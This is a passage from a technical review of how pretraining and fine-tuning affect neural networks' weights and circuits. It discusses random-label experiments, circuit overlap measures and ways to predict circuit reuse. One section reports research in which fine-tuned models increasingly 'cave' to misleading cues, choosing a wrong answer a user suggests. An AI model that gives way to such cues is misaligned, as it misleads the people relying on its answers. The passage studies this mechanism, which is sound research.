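- The result depends on how many features and data points we compare. Juodelyte and colleagues therefore sampled 64 features and about 20,000 data points from each layer.
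- Every pair of weighted sums counts equally, even if one carries most of the information the network uses and another is mostly noise.
- High similarity doesn't show that the later layers still use those features.

A layer can stay highly similar before and after training without any pretraining. Raghu and colleagues used CCA on ResNet-50 and found that its lowest layers stayed similar to their starting point even when it was random. Large networks may have so many weights that they can learn a task without changing their lowest layers much.

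Juodelyte and colleagues also compared the ImageNet and RadImageNet networks with each other. On the knee scans, for example, fine-tuning both networks on the same images made their features less similar but their predictions more similar.

### Random labels and random pixels

In all these experiments, pretrained features could have been useful because both stages used meaningful images or labels. Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, removed that possibility by making the target task meaningless. They gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images a random label from ten options and trained a small convolutional network to memorise the labels.

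Training accuracy starts at 10% and rises along an S-shaped curve to 100%. Yu and Guth measured training time by the curve's midpoint, where accuracy rises fastest, and tested how different kinds of pretraining changed it.

In one experiment, a network memorised random labels faster after it had been trained on a different set of random labels for the same images. After about five epochs (passes through the data), each extra epoch of pretraining saved roughly one epoch of fine-tuning. This still held when the two stages used different CIFAR-10 images.

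Pretraining on images made of random pixels helped even more at first, but the benefit soon levelled off. For a range of pretraining lengths, training on random pixels and then on the target task was quicker overall than training on the target task alone.

Pretraining on CIFAR-10 images with random labels helped only if the labels stayed fixed. When Yu and Guth assigned new random labels after every epoch, the network later learned more slowly than one with no pretraining. But when they generated new random-pixel images after every epoch, some of the benefit remained, even though pretraining accuracy stayed at chance.

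To find which weights carried the benefit, they kept one type of weight from pretraining and reset the others. They also measured how much each type had grown, using the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Finally, they shrank the weights they had kept to their original overall size and fine-tuned the network again:

| Weights kept | Growth under random labels | Growth under random pixels | Speed benefit after shrinking |
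|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 23.70 times | 14.40 times | Disappears |
| Convolutional layers | 1.14 times | 1.19 times | Remains, but weaker for random pixels |
| Batch normalisation | 1.05 times | 1.01 times | Not tested; little benefit to begin with |

Batch normalisation rescales each feature to a standard range and then applies a learned scale and shift.

The last layer sped up training only because its weights had grown, much like v in the example at the start of this section, and its learned pattern made no difference.

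The convolutional result is harder to interpret because batch normalisation follows every convolutional layer and cancels any overall change in the size of that layer's output. Shrinking all the weights in such a layer can therefore change how quickly it learns but not the features it passes on, which makes it less surprising that this part of the benefit survives.

Yu and Guth therefore also tested the structure of the convolutional weights. They split each layer's weight matrix W, which has n rows, into three parts:

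W = USVᵀ

S and V determine the covariance of the weights, VS²Vᵀ/n. The covariance describes which combinations of inputs the layer's filters respond to most strongly as a group, but not what each filter does. When Yu and Guth kept S and V and reset U, part of the speed benefit remained. When they kept U and reset S and V, the benefit vanished. After short pretraining, keeping only the covariance worked better than keeping all the convolutional weights, but after longer pretraining it worked worse.

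So pretraining left something useful in the convolutional layers beyond a change of scale. It is debatable whether to call this a reused feature. A network pretrained on random pixels hasn't learned to recognise anything in natural images. Neither network had a mechanism that already produced the target labels, so under the working definition of reuse, the task had no mechanism to reuse.

These experiments cover only one small network and one set of natural images, and Yu and Guth ran the rescaling test on only a few representative random seeds. More importantly, they measured training speed. No network can predict random labels for new images, so the experiment can't be used to test whether weight scale affects accuracy on held-out examples. It does show that a study of transfer should check for differences in weight scale before attributing a speedup to reused features.

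### Weight statistics in language models

There is some evidence that weight statistics can improve final performance in language models too. In *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, Wu, Li and Liang (2022) first trained T5-Small, a model with 60 million parameters, to copy sequences of random tokens while leaving out repeats. After fine-tuning on six tasks, including summarisation and code translation, this model achieved 65% of the average gain from pretraining on ordinary text.

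Wu and colleagues then tried random weights that matched only the mean and standard deviation of each weight matrix in the synthetically pretrained model. These achieved 39% of the gain from ordinary pretraining. Changing a single number, the starting value of the scale parameters just before the attention layers, achieved 21%. The standard random initialisation was therefore probably a poor choice for these tasks, and some of pretraining's apparent benefit may have come from correcting it.

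In more recent experiments, weight statistics explain less of the benefit of pretraining. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues pretrained small transformers on simple synthetic sequences, then shuffled the weights within each layer before fine-tuning. Shuffling greatly reduced the benefit for addition and for retrieving an item from a sequence, while sorting and language modelling kept more of it. In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025), shuffling removed the gains that vision transformers got from similar pretraining. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) also concludes that the benefits depend on the precise structure of the weights.

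Copying the statistics of pretrained weights can even do harm. In *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026), new GPT-2-style models did worse on a grammar test when their random weights were scaled to match pretrained models, component by component, than when they used a standard initialisation. Models that started from the pretrained weights themselves remained competitive. The experiment tested language-model pretraining, not fine-tuning.

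Even when the precise weights matter, keeping more of them doesn't necessarily help. Shinnick and colleagues pretrained a transformer to repeat its input and then fine-tuned it on the retrieval task. It reached 18.8% accuracy when they copied all the pretrained weights, but 99.0% when they copied only the attention layers and randomly initialized the rest.

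## Language models in which accuracy and circuit reuse come apart

Unlike a network that has to memorise random labels, most language models can already do many tasks to some degree before fine-tuning. Researchers have compared their circuits before and after fine-tuning and found that the same rise in accuracy can accompany quite different changes to the circuits.

### Accuracy rises and the old circuit still works

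In the box experiment of Prakash and colleagues, a model reads a list such as "The apple is in Box F, the cup is in Box Q" and must complete "Box F contains the". There are seven boxes, so a guess is right 14% of the time. Llama-7B got 66% right, and the two arithmetic-trained versions described earlier, Goat-7B (trained with adapters) and FLoat-7B (trained without them), got 82%. Neither had trained on boxes, so the improvement was a side effect of the arithmetic training.

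The base model's circuit has 72 heads in four groups. Five heads collect information about the part of the list where the box appears. Another 20 compute the position of the correct object, and seven pass that position to the end of the text. The remaining 40, the value fetchers, attend to that position and copy the object's name to the output.

To find out what each group of heads does, Prakash and colleagues patched head outputs from one sentence into another. For example, they took the outputs of the position heads from a sentence that asks about its third box and inserted them while the model processed a sentence that asks about its first. The model then tended to name the third object in the second sentence. The heads therefore carry a position, because a head that carried a name would have brought over the object from the other sentence. In the fine-tuned models, the same heads did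 the same jobs, and the value fetchers did theirs better.

Prakash and colleagues then patched one group of heads at a time from Goat-7B into Llama-7B to find out which step had improved. Replacing the value fetchers made Llama-7B as accurate as Goat-7B, and replacing the position transmitters also improved its accuracy substantially. Patches from FLoat-7B had similar effects.

The transmitter result is more informative, even though the improvement was smaller. The value fetchers write the answer almost directly to the output, so copying their output into Llama-7B comes close to copying Goat-7B's answers. The transmitters carry only a position, so copying their output can help only if Llama-7B's own value fetchers can use a position that Goat-7B computed. The improvement therefore suggests that both models represent position in much the same way.

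When Prakash and colleagues searched for the box circuit in Goat-7B from scratch, they found 175 heads, compared with 72 in the original circuit. Only 54 heads were in both (a head with two roles counts twice), which gives a Jaccard index of 54/193, or 0.28. The original 72 heads alone still give Goat-7B 89% of its accuracy, though someone who measured only overlap would probably conclude that fine-tuning had replaced the circuit.

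Some of this growth may come from how the circuits were found. Path patching ranks heads by importance but doesn't provide a cutoff. Prakash and colleagues started with 90 heads for Llama-7B and 200 for Goat-7B, then removed those that contributed little. Some of the extra heads also seem to have been useful before fine-tuning. Llama-7B, with its weights unchanged, scored 77% when only the Goat-7B circuit's heads were active, 11 points higher than when all its heads were active. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of the disabled heads were lowering the score of the right answer.

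Random sets of 72 heads scored near zero, so not just any 72 heads would do, but the circuit of an unrelated task would have been a harder test. Prakash and colleagues also left every MLP block active, so the result is only about attention heads. It shows that the old heads are enough for most of Goat-7B's accuracy, but it does not show that Goat-7B needs them. Their removal tests on Goat-7B used groups of heads from its own larger circuit. Removing its 28 position transmitters, for instance, lowered accuracy from 82% to 13%.

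Still, the old heads are sufficient and do the same job as before, which is strong evidence of reuse. It doesn't show that more accurate models reuse more. Vicuna-7B, a third version of Llama-7B with further training on user conversations, scored only 67% on boxes. The old circuit accounted for 97% of that accuracy, compared with 88% and 89% for the two better models. The least accurate of the three therefore relied most on the old heads, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

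### Accuracy rises and the connections change

One might expect a model that already gets 66% to build on what it has. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argue that earlier studies found mostly strengthening because their base models were already fairly good at the task. (This is a different Wang from the one who led the original IOI study.) They therefore chose arithmetic tasks on which the base model does badly. Most of their experiments use Pythia-1.4B with LoRA adapters:

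| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after, rank-32 adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 18.3% | 80.5% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 96.3% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 15.7% | 92.7% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 92.8% |
| Evaluating a linear function | 32.0% | 98.6% |

They extracted a circuit at the start and at ten checkpoints during training. Each time they used EAP-IG and kept the 5% of connections with the highest scores. To measure how fast the circuit changed, they counted how many components or connections entered or left it between one checkpoint and the next, divided by the number in the initial circuit, and averaged over all the steps:

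change rate = (1/n) Σₜ (changes from checkpoint t to t + 1) / (size of the initial circuit)

On the three tasks Wang and colleagues examined most closely, the circuit's connections changed at two to three times the rate of its components. Most of the connections that entered or left the circuit were in the middle layers, while the early layers hardly changed. The pattern was similar with full fine-tuning, with two other kinds of adapter, and in two larger models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits by reconnecting components that mostly stay the same.

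The change rate doesn't measure how different the final circuit is from the first. Suppose a circuit has 100 connections, and the same ten drop out at one checkpoint and return at the next, over and over. After ten steps the change rate is 10%, but the final circuit is identical to the first. Connections with scores close to the 5% cutoff could easily behave like this.

Connections are also likely to change more than components in almost any comparison, because a head stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its connections does. If a head has five connections and training replaces four of them, the list of connections changes a lot, but the list of heads may not change at all. So the factor of two or three partly reflects how the two lists are related.

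Some of the measured change in connections may be noise from the extraction method. Bayat Makou and colleagues found an overlap of only 0.385 between repeated extractions from an unchanged Pythia-1.4b, though with another algorithm and another task. In a related test, which they call robustness, Wang and colleagues altered between 10% and 90% of the examples, extracted the circuit again, and measured how many connections it shared with the original. Circuits from the pretrained and fine-tuned models were more stable than circuits from a network with random weights, which is some evidence that EAP-IG finds real structure in a model that gets most answers wrong. But they didn't compare these scores with the changes during fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of the change rate is noise.

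It is unlikely to be all noise. The number of changes fell steadily as training went on and accuracy levelled off, whereas pure extraction noise would have no particular reason to fall. Wang and colleagues also put the changes to practical use. They identified the five layers in which connections had changed most, then fine-tuned the base model again with larger adapters in those layers (rank 32, and rank 8 elsewhere). They compared this with larger adapters in five random layers:

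| Task | Larger adapters in the most changed layers | Larger adapters in random layers |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 82.7% | 77.5% |
| Multiplication and division | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 92.2% | 81.7% |
| Least common multiple | 92.6% | 90.4% |
| Evaluating a linear function | 99.4% | 97.7% |

The results, each averaged over five random seeds, suggest that the changes in connections contain information about where training has the most effect. However, Wang and colleagues also chose special learning rates for the layers that changed most, and they don't report whether they did the same for the random layers.

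These results don't settle whether the fine-tuned models reuse a pretrained mechanism. Before fine-tuning, the addition circuit reproduced about 78% of the model's behaviour on Wang and colleagues' measure, but the model was usually wrong, so the circuit was reproducing mostly wrong answers. The circuit may contain a weak version of the right method, or only general components for reading numbers and writing an answer. Ablating the base circuit in the fine-tuned model would help to distinguish these possibilities, but Wang and colleagues didn't run that test.

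They did compare circuits for different tasks. Of the 1,000 highest-scoring connections for addition and subtraction, 357 were also in the top 1,000 for multiplication and division, and 286 were in the top 1,000 for sequences. They did not report the same count for one task before and after fine-tuning, so we can't judge whether the circuits before and after training have more in common than circuits for two different tasks.

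### Accuracy is already high and the circuit still shifts

If low starting accuracy explains why connections change, circuits for tasks that the base model already does well should stay the same. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B in *Navigating by Old Maps*. They were examining a popular fine-tuning method that finds the components responsible for a task and trains only those. This makes sense only if the same components matter before and after training.

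Chen and colleagues trained all the weights of each model on a target task while also training it to keep its answers on a second dataset, usually OpenBookQA, which consists of school science questions. They treated each weight matrix in an attention head or MLP block as a separate component. For every connection from one component to another, they patched the connection and recorded how much the output changed. This is the connection's effect, I. Their main measure, Circuit Distance, adds up how much the effects change:

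CD = Σ | I_before - I_after |

They then divide by the largest range of effects, so that tasks with different scales are comparable.

Circuit Distance has the advantage that it doesn't need a cutoff, so a connection can't add to it merely by slipping from just above a threshold to just below. But it treats strengthening and replacement alike. Here is an invented example with three connections:

| Connection | Effect in base model | Effect if fine-tuning strengthens B | Effect if C replaces B |
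|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Circuit Distance from base model | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The distance is 0.4 in both cases, but under the working definition, the strengthened model reuses its mechanism, while the other model has at least partly rerouted it.

In Gender, one of the target tasks, the model chooses the right pronoun, as in "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't he". Mistral-7B was more than 85% accurate before fine-tuning and gained only 3.4 points from it. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe its circuit as changing drastically and replacing numerous critical components. They cite Circuit Distances as evidence, but no count of the components that entered or left the circuit. The distance also rises when existing connections get stronger or weaker, so it can't by itself show that components were replaced.

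They compared Gender and two other tasks on which the model started above 70% with three tasks on which it started below 40%. SST2 is judging whether a film review is positive, Winogrande is working out what a sentence refers to, and Agreement is choosing words such as "themselves". Circuit Distances are in units of 10⁻⁵:

| Task | Starting accuracy | Gain in points | Circuit Distance, attention | Circuit Distance, MLP | Circuit Stability, attention |
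|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Above 70% | 3.4 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| SST2 | Above 70% | 22.5 | 1.12 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Winogrande | Above 70% | 14.8 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| True-or-false logic | Below 40% | 39.5 | 1.35 | 1.11 | 0.50 |
| Arithmetic | Below 40% | 32.6 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Agreement | Below 40% | 29.7 | 1.89 | 0.98 | 0.53 |

In the attention heads, the three tasks with high accuracy before fine-tuning all shifted less than the three with low accuracy. The average distance was 0.98 for the first group and 1.64 for the second. This is evidence that accuracy before fine-tuning partly predicts how much a circuit will change, which counts against the claim that accuracy and mechanism are entirely separate. However, with six tasks, a perfect split like this would happen by chance one time in 20. The MLP blocks don't show the same split, because arithmetic, which started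 with low accuracy, shifted less than Gender, which started with high accuracy.

For each task on which the model started well, Chen and colleagues selected 500 examples that it already got right, so that its starting accuracy was 100%. This higher starting accuracy didn't reduce the average distance in the attention heads, which was 0.97, practically the same as before. Accuracy fell by 2.7 to 6.9 points.

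As with circuit overlap, a distance of 0.89 means little without a baseline from repeated extractions, which Chen and colleagues don't report. They publish distances that start at 0 before training, presumably because they compare the base circuit with itself. Their closest measurement of noise is Circuit Stability, in the last column of the table. They drew two random samples, each with a fifth of the task's data, extracted a circuit from each, and computed the Spearman correlation between the two circuits' rankings of connections by effect. For Gender, the correlation was 0.68 in the attention heads, so two samples from the same model gave noticeably different rankings.

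The column suggests another explanation for the main result. The three tasks that started badly have the largest distances and also the least stable circuits, at 0.45 to 0.53. If their effects are harder to measure, their distances would be larger even if fine-tuning had changed all six circuits equally. We can't correct for this by subtracting a rank correlation from a distance, but extracting the circuits repeatedly from the base model would show how much of the gap it explains.

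Accuracy alone is hard to interpret because its relationship to circuit change can be positive, negative or close to zero, depending on what differs between the runs. Across the six tasks above, larger gains in accuracy mostly went with larger distances in the attention heads (Kendall's tau is 0.6). In another experiment from the same study, Chen and colleagues kept the target task fixed (continuing a repeated sequence) and varied how many other tasks the model had to preserve. As that number rose from zero to ten, the gain fell from 39.0 to 23.1 points and the distance rose from 1.43 to 1.85, with a tau of -1 across the five settings. They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on IOI with either 500 or 100,000 examples. The gain was 28.5 points with the small dataset and 36.1 with the large one, but the distance was almost the same, at 1.57 and 1.50.

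Chen and colleagues also tested whether the old circuit can be used to choose which components to train. For arithmetic, they trained only the 800 components that mattered most in the base model and froze the rest. This worked about as well as training 800 random components, while choosing components from the circuit found after an earlier fine-tuning run worked better. They take this as evidence that the old circuit is out of date. It might be, but the best components to train need not be the ones the trained model uses, because a frozen component still computes its output and the model can keep depending on it.

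### Accuracy is low in one format and existing heads come into play

A base model's starting accuracy can be badly misleading about what it can do if the test uses an unfamiliar format. *Many Biases, One Circuit* tested Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions in two formats. The base model got 48% right in plain text but only 3% in chat format, which adds markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. Four of the six base models in the study rarely answered correctly in chat format.

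Here, a model "caves" when the prompt contains a misleading cue, such as a user suggesting a wrong option, and the model chooses that option. In most of the fine-tuning experiments, the caving rate is the share of all cued questions on which the model caves. The base models tested already caved often in plain text. They seemed to cave much less in chat format, largely because they gave few sensible answers of any kind.

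Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue, raised both its accuracy without cues and its rate of caving to cues. On 400 questions in chat format, accuracy without cues rose from 3% to between 48% and 54% in three runs, and caving rose from about 21% to between 86% and 94%. A version trained on 939,000 examples caved 80% of the time.

Much of this caving ran through the eight heads described earlier. The researchers had found those heads in an aligned model, which left open whether the base model could already use them. To test this, they put eight turns of ordinary dialogue before the question without changing the base model's weights, and caving rose from 22% to 69%. Patching six heads, three that attend to the suggested option and three that affect the answer more directly, reversed 53% of the answers that had changed, compared with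 at most 7% for random sets of six. The heads and their ability to carry the cue must therefore have existed before fine-tuning.

In another test, the researchers copied the query and output weights of the same six heads from the base model into the version fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. If fine-tuning had taught these heads to follow cues, restoring their old weights should have reduced caving, but the rate was 81% to 82% with the old weights and 80% without them. Weights elsewhere did affect caving. When the researchers copied the fine-tuned weights of the first 12 layers into the base model, caving rose from 21% to 90%, and accuracy without cues rose from 3% to 72%.

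The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning changed the information that reaches these heads and left their own function mostly unchanged. The copying test has limits, because a copied head still receives its input from the fine-tuned layers below, and other weights in the circuit may have changed. It is still useful alongside patching, because it shows whether the important change happened inside the heads that patching shows the model depends on.

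When the training data was 200 examples of computer code instead of general assistant examples, caving reached 81% to 91%, almost as high as before. Patching the same eight heads reversed only 37% to 58% of the changed answers, compared with 54% to 73% after general training. Patching random sets of eight heads reversed at most 4%. So the two kinds of training seem to have produced models that behaved similarly but relied on the known heads to different degrees, even though they started from the same base model. There were only three general runs and five code runs, and the ranges overlap slightly, but the result is close to the invented example of two copies of one model.

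A later study compared models from two families, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. It included only questions that a model answered correctly without a cue at both points, so uncued accuracy on those questions was 100% each time. The cue still had a larger effect after this stage in 12 of 13 tests. In one model from each family, the researchers replaced one version's attention patterns in six middle layers with those of the other version. This moved the effect of a suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level. In one of these two models, the initial random controls that happened to include an important later layer worked about as well, so the researchers had to repeat the controls without that layer.

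These results show that a base model can already have working heads for a behaviour despite 3% accuracy in one format, and that a little unrelated training can bring those heads into use. The behaviour here is following misleading cues, which makes the model give wrong answers, so the results don't show whether the mechanism that finds the right answers was reused.

### Accuracy disappears and the mechanism stays

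An earlier paper, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), describes the opposite case. Jain, Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned small transformers on tasks with exact rules. They built some of these models with Tracr, which turns a written program into transformer weights, so they knew the original mechanism in advance. They trained others on artificial strings. For example, a model that had learned to count one letter would learn to count another and stop giving the right count for the first.

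The model's low accuracy on the original task suggested that it had lost the first ability. Jain and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning it on that task again. In many cases the ability returned after only a few training steps, faster than models that had never had it could learn it. They concluded that fine-tuning had usually left the old mechanism in place and added a small set of changes, which they called a wrapper, that kept the mechanism from determining the answer.

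Fast relearning alone would be weak evidence that the model kept its ability to count, since the random-label experiments showed that larger weights can also speed up training. But Jain and colleagues also restored the old behaviour by removing a small number of weights or neurons. Removing parts of a network can't give it the ability to count, so the model must still have had it.

Under the working definition, a mechanism that survives without affecting the answers isn't being reused, though the model can easily start using it again. This matters to anyone who fine-tunes a model to remove a behaviour and then checks only that the behaviour has stopped. However, as Prakash and colleagues point out, these were controlled experiments on artificial models. In their own work, they tried to find out whether established language models behave similarly.

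### Do the studies disagree?

Three studies of how fine-tuning affects circuits reach conclusions that seem incompatible because each measured something different. Prakash and colleagues tested whether the old heads were still enough to do the task, and concluded that fine-tuning preserves the circuit. Wang and colleagues counted what entered and left the circuit, and concluded that fine-tuning forms new ones. Chen and colleagues added up changes in the strength of connections, and concluded that circuits undergo drastic shifts.

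In the box experiment, 18 heads left the circuit between Llama-7B and Goat-7B, and 121 joined it. Applying Wang and colleagues' change rate to these heads gives 193%, or 139 changes to a circuit that began with 72 heads. The same fine-tuned model therefore looks like a clear case of reuse in one test and like an almost entirely new circuit in another. Circuit Distance would probably also be high, because the value fetchers had become stronger.

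There may still be a real difference between the models. Llama-7B started at 66% on boxes, while Pythia-1.4B started at 18% on addition, and a model with only a weak mechanism may have to build more of a new one. The comparison of tasks by Chen and colleagues also suggests this, although noise could explain part of it. The models were also trained differently. Goat-7B never trained on boxes, whereas the other two studies trained models directly on the task they measured. Finding out whether the disagreement is real would require running the same ablation test on all of these models.

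None of these studies computed LEEP, the H-score, LogME or any other transferability score. They show that accuracy and measures of circuit reuse can separate in language models, but not that a particular score fails to predict reuse. A score might have ranked these models correctly on both. The table lists the main result of each study, with Circuit Distance again in units of 10⁻⁵:

| Study | Models and task | Accuracy before and after | Measure of change | Control |
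|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | Llama-7B, fine-tuned on arithmetic and tested on boxes | 66%, then 82% | The 72 old heads alone give 88% to 89% of the new accuracy | Random sets of heads: about 1% accuracy |
| Wang and colleagues | Mainly Pythia-1.4B, on five arithmetic tasks | 16% to 40%, then 81% to 99% | Connections change two to three times as fast as components | Circuits from a random network are less stable; no baseline for the change rate |
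| Chen and colleagues | Mistral-7B, choosing pronouns | Above 85%, then 3.4 points higher | Circuit Distance of 0.89 (attention) and 0.95 (MLP) | Stability across two samples of data; no distance for an unchanged model |
| *Many Biases, One Circuit* | Llama-3.1-8B, multiple-choice questions with misleading cues | 3%, then 48% to 54%, in chat format without cues | Patching eight heads reverses 54% to 73% of changed answers | Random sets of eight heads: at most 3% |
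| Jain and colleagues | Small transformers, on tasks with exact rules | High, then low on the original task | The ability returns after a few training steps | Models that never had the ability learn more slowly |

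## How to test a predictor of reuse

Nobody appears to have tested whether a transferability score predicts how much a fine-tuned language model depends on its old circuit. The closest attempt is *Beyond Static Interpretability*, published in August 2026. Before fine-tuning Mistral-7B, Hang Chen, Jiaying Zhu and Wenya Wang tried to predict which of its components would matter most afterwards.

### Extrapolating from a light trial run

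Their method assumes that the first small step of fine-tuning points roughly towards the final model. It works like this:

1. Fine-tune the base model on 1% of the training data, for one pass and at 1% of the usual learning rate. Call the resulting small change in the weights Δθ.
2. Estimate each component's effect on the answer in the base model, in much the same way as EAP-IG.
3. Estimate how fast the effect changes as the weights move in the direction of Δθ, both at the base model and at a point K times as far along.
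4. Multiply the average of these two rates by K, and add the result to the effect in the base model.
5. Repeat this for ten random values of K, average the results and rank the components.

If s₀ and s_K are the two rates, the predicted effect is

E_predicted = E_base + K · (s₀ + s_K)/2

Suppose a head has an effect of 0.10 in the base model. Its effect grows by 0.002 per Δθ at first and by 0.006 per Δθ at K = 50. The two rates average 0.004, so the predicted effect is 0.10 + 50 × 0.004 = 0.30. The prediction will be poor if training soon changes direction, because the method only follows a straight line.

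To check their predictions, Chen, Zhu and Wang fully fine-tuned the model and found the 50 components with the largest effects. These are the shares of those 50 that each ranking also had in its top 50:

| Task | Ranking from the base model | Ranking after the trial run | Extrapolated ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction (continuing a repeated pattern) | 22% | 18% | 28% |
| Gender (choosing a pronoun) | 18% | 22% | 36% |
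| IOI | 20% | 22% | 32% |
| Docstring (naming the next parameter in code documentation) | 24% | 22% | 28% |

The extrapolated ranking of components is the best on every task. The extrapolated ranking of individual weights is also the best, with 30% to 34% compared with 20% to 26% for the base model's ranking.

An overlap of 28% to 36% means that 14 to 18 of the 50 components were predicted correctly. Chen, Zhu and Wang give no figure for random rankings, but some of their components rank below 2,000th, so two random sets of 50 would share about one component (50 × 50 / 2,000 = 1.25). The prediction is clearly better than chance, but we can't tell how good it is without the baselines from repeated extractions and unrelated tasks.

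We also don't know how high the overlap could have been. If two full fine-tuning runs with different seeds share only 40% of their top 50, a prediction that gets 32% right is close to the limit. The paper reports a perfect correlation between rankings across fine-tuning seeds, but this doesn't measure how much the runs agree, because it compares predicted rankings, which are made before fine-tuning and don't depend on the seed.

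The top 50 is also an odd target, because the top ten components account for nearly 90% of the total effect in their estimates. A prediction that found only those ten of the 50 would score 20%, lower than every extrapolated ranking in the table.

Even a perfect top 50 would only predict where the mechanism will be after fine-tuning. For the top components, the effect in the base model was at least ten times smaller than the extrapolated change, so the method mostly picks components that it predicts will become important. Some of these may already be part of the mechanism and get stronger, while others may gain a new function.

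### Accuracy as a check on the prediction

Chen, Zhu and Wang also tested whether their ranking helps with fine-tuning. They gave components with higher ranks larger LoRA adapters, keeping the average size the same, and compared accuracy on logic, language understanding and arithmetic:

| How they ranked the components | Logic | Language understanding | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 99.64% | 96.86% | 76.41% |
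| From the base model's circuit | 99.75% | 96.33% | 83.52% |
| After the trial run | 99.96% | 96.21% | 99.60% |
| By extrapolation | 100.00% | 97.55% | 100.00% |

On language understanding, a random ranking did half a point better than the base circuit, so someone who used accuracy as the test might conclude that the base circuit is irrelevant to the fine-tuned model. On arithmetic, they would conclude the opposite, because the base circuit did seven points better than random, and the extrapolated ranking nearly 24 points better.

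Neither result shows which components the fine-tuned model uses. If a task is easy to learn from almost anywhere in the model, the placement of the large adapters hardly affects accuracy, whatever mechanism the model ends up with. On arithmetic, the ranking after the trial run gave 16 points more accuracy than the base circuit. But on the four tasks in the overlap table, those two rankings matched the fine-tuned model equally badly, at 21% each on average. Because the tasks differ, these results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to treat an accuracy gain as evidence that a ranking has found the right components.

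The arithmetic result also depends on how researchers use the ranking. In their earlier study, Chen and colleagues froze every component outside the base circuit, and the circuit beat a random choice only when they made it larger.

For language understanding, the main results in *Beyond Static Interpretability* give 87.55% for the extrapolated ranking of components and 86.31% for the version that ranks individual weights, but the comparison above gives 97.55% and 96.31% for what seem to be the same experiments. Both differences are exactly ten points, while the logic and arithmetic figures match. The paper also gives 97.55% for SST-2 alone, so the comparison may cover only that dataset, or one set of figures may contain a typing error. The random ranking's half-point advantage could hold under either explanation, but it needs checking before anyone relies on it.

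### Studies that come close

Several other studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how closely tasks are related or how well circuits transfer, but none seems to test a forecast of reuse. The literature is growing quickly, so such a test may exist.

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, studied 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks, such as sentiment classification and translation. For each pair, they measured how many important components the two tasks shared. They then fine-tuned a model on one task and measured how much worse it became at the other. Performance dropped more when the tasks shared more components. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning preserved some of the performance the model would otherwise have lost, which suggests that changes to those components caused part of the drop.

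This tests whether overlap predicts interference. It measures performance on the second task, so it doesn't show whether the model used an old mechanism for the first one. *An empirical study of task and feature correlations* (2025) is about the reuse of pretrained models, but it too measures accuracy and a related metric of correct predictions.

Two other papers do measure how well circuits transfer. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reports that a circuit found for one semantic relation works better on closely related relations than on distant ones, although much of the transfer comes from heads that all the relations share. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) describes a way to map circuits from one model to another, and how well this works depends partly on how related the tasks are. These findings make it plausible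 that relatedness predicts reuse. Testing this would require measuring relatedness before fine-tuning the model, then checking what happened to the base circuit.

### Fixing the score and the outcome in advance

Researchers should decide every detail of a score before they look at a fine-tuned model. Otherwise they may tune the score to the results it is supposed to predict.

The overlap figures above have this weakness. To find a good range for K, Chen, Zhu and Wang tried values from 0 to 100 and compared each prediction with the fully fine-tuned model. Values up to 10 worked best for IOI, Gender and Docstring, which the base model already did fairly well. For tasks with a starting accuracy near zero, values between 10 and 80 worked well. They also trained a small network to choose K from the base model's internal states, but they trained it on the same overlap. They chose to use 1% of the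 data partly because it gave more overlap on IOI, one of the four tasks in the table.

It would be better to choose these settings on one group of tasks and report the overlap on another. The pattern in K still suggests that a model's starting accuracy may partly predict how much its mechanism has to change. If so, few-shot performance would be worth including in a proper test.

The risk of finding a correlation by chance grows with the number of versions of a score that researchers try. Suppose a score has no relationship with reuse, and we test it on 30 combinations of model and task. The correlation will typically differ from zero by about 1/√29, or 0.19. If we try 20 unrelated versions of the score and keep the best, we should expect a correlation of about 0.35 by chance.

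Researchers also need to define the mechanistic outcome in advance. As the box experiment showed, the same fine-tuned model can look like a clear case of reuse or an almost entirely new circuit, depending on the measure. Anyone who chooses a measure after seeing the results can probably find one that makes a score look good. The definition also needs to be specific, because Li and colleagues found that the layers whose attention patterns changed most during fine-tuning were often not the ones with the most important components. A score could therefore predict the amount of change without predicting which layers matter most for the task.

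Two studies show that advance commitments are practical in this field. *Many Biases, One Circuit* required in advance that swapping attention in the six middle layers shift a model's behaviour more than twice as much as the strongest random control. One of its two models failed this rule, so the study repeated the controls with 20 new random sets per model, each of which shifted behaviour by less than 30% of the difference between the two versions. Without the rule, readers might not have learned that a later layer also mattered.

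He and colleagues registered 223 claims about the internals of seven language models, along with a predicted range for the number of interventions each would need. They confirmed 220 of the claims, and 89% stayed within the predicted range.

### Testing dependence and function

The outcome should start with ablation, since reuse requires the fine-tuned model to depend on the base circuit. Li and Subramani turn their comparison with matched random sets into a measure that we can also apply to a base circuit in a fine-tuned model:

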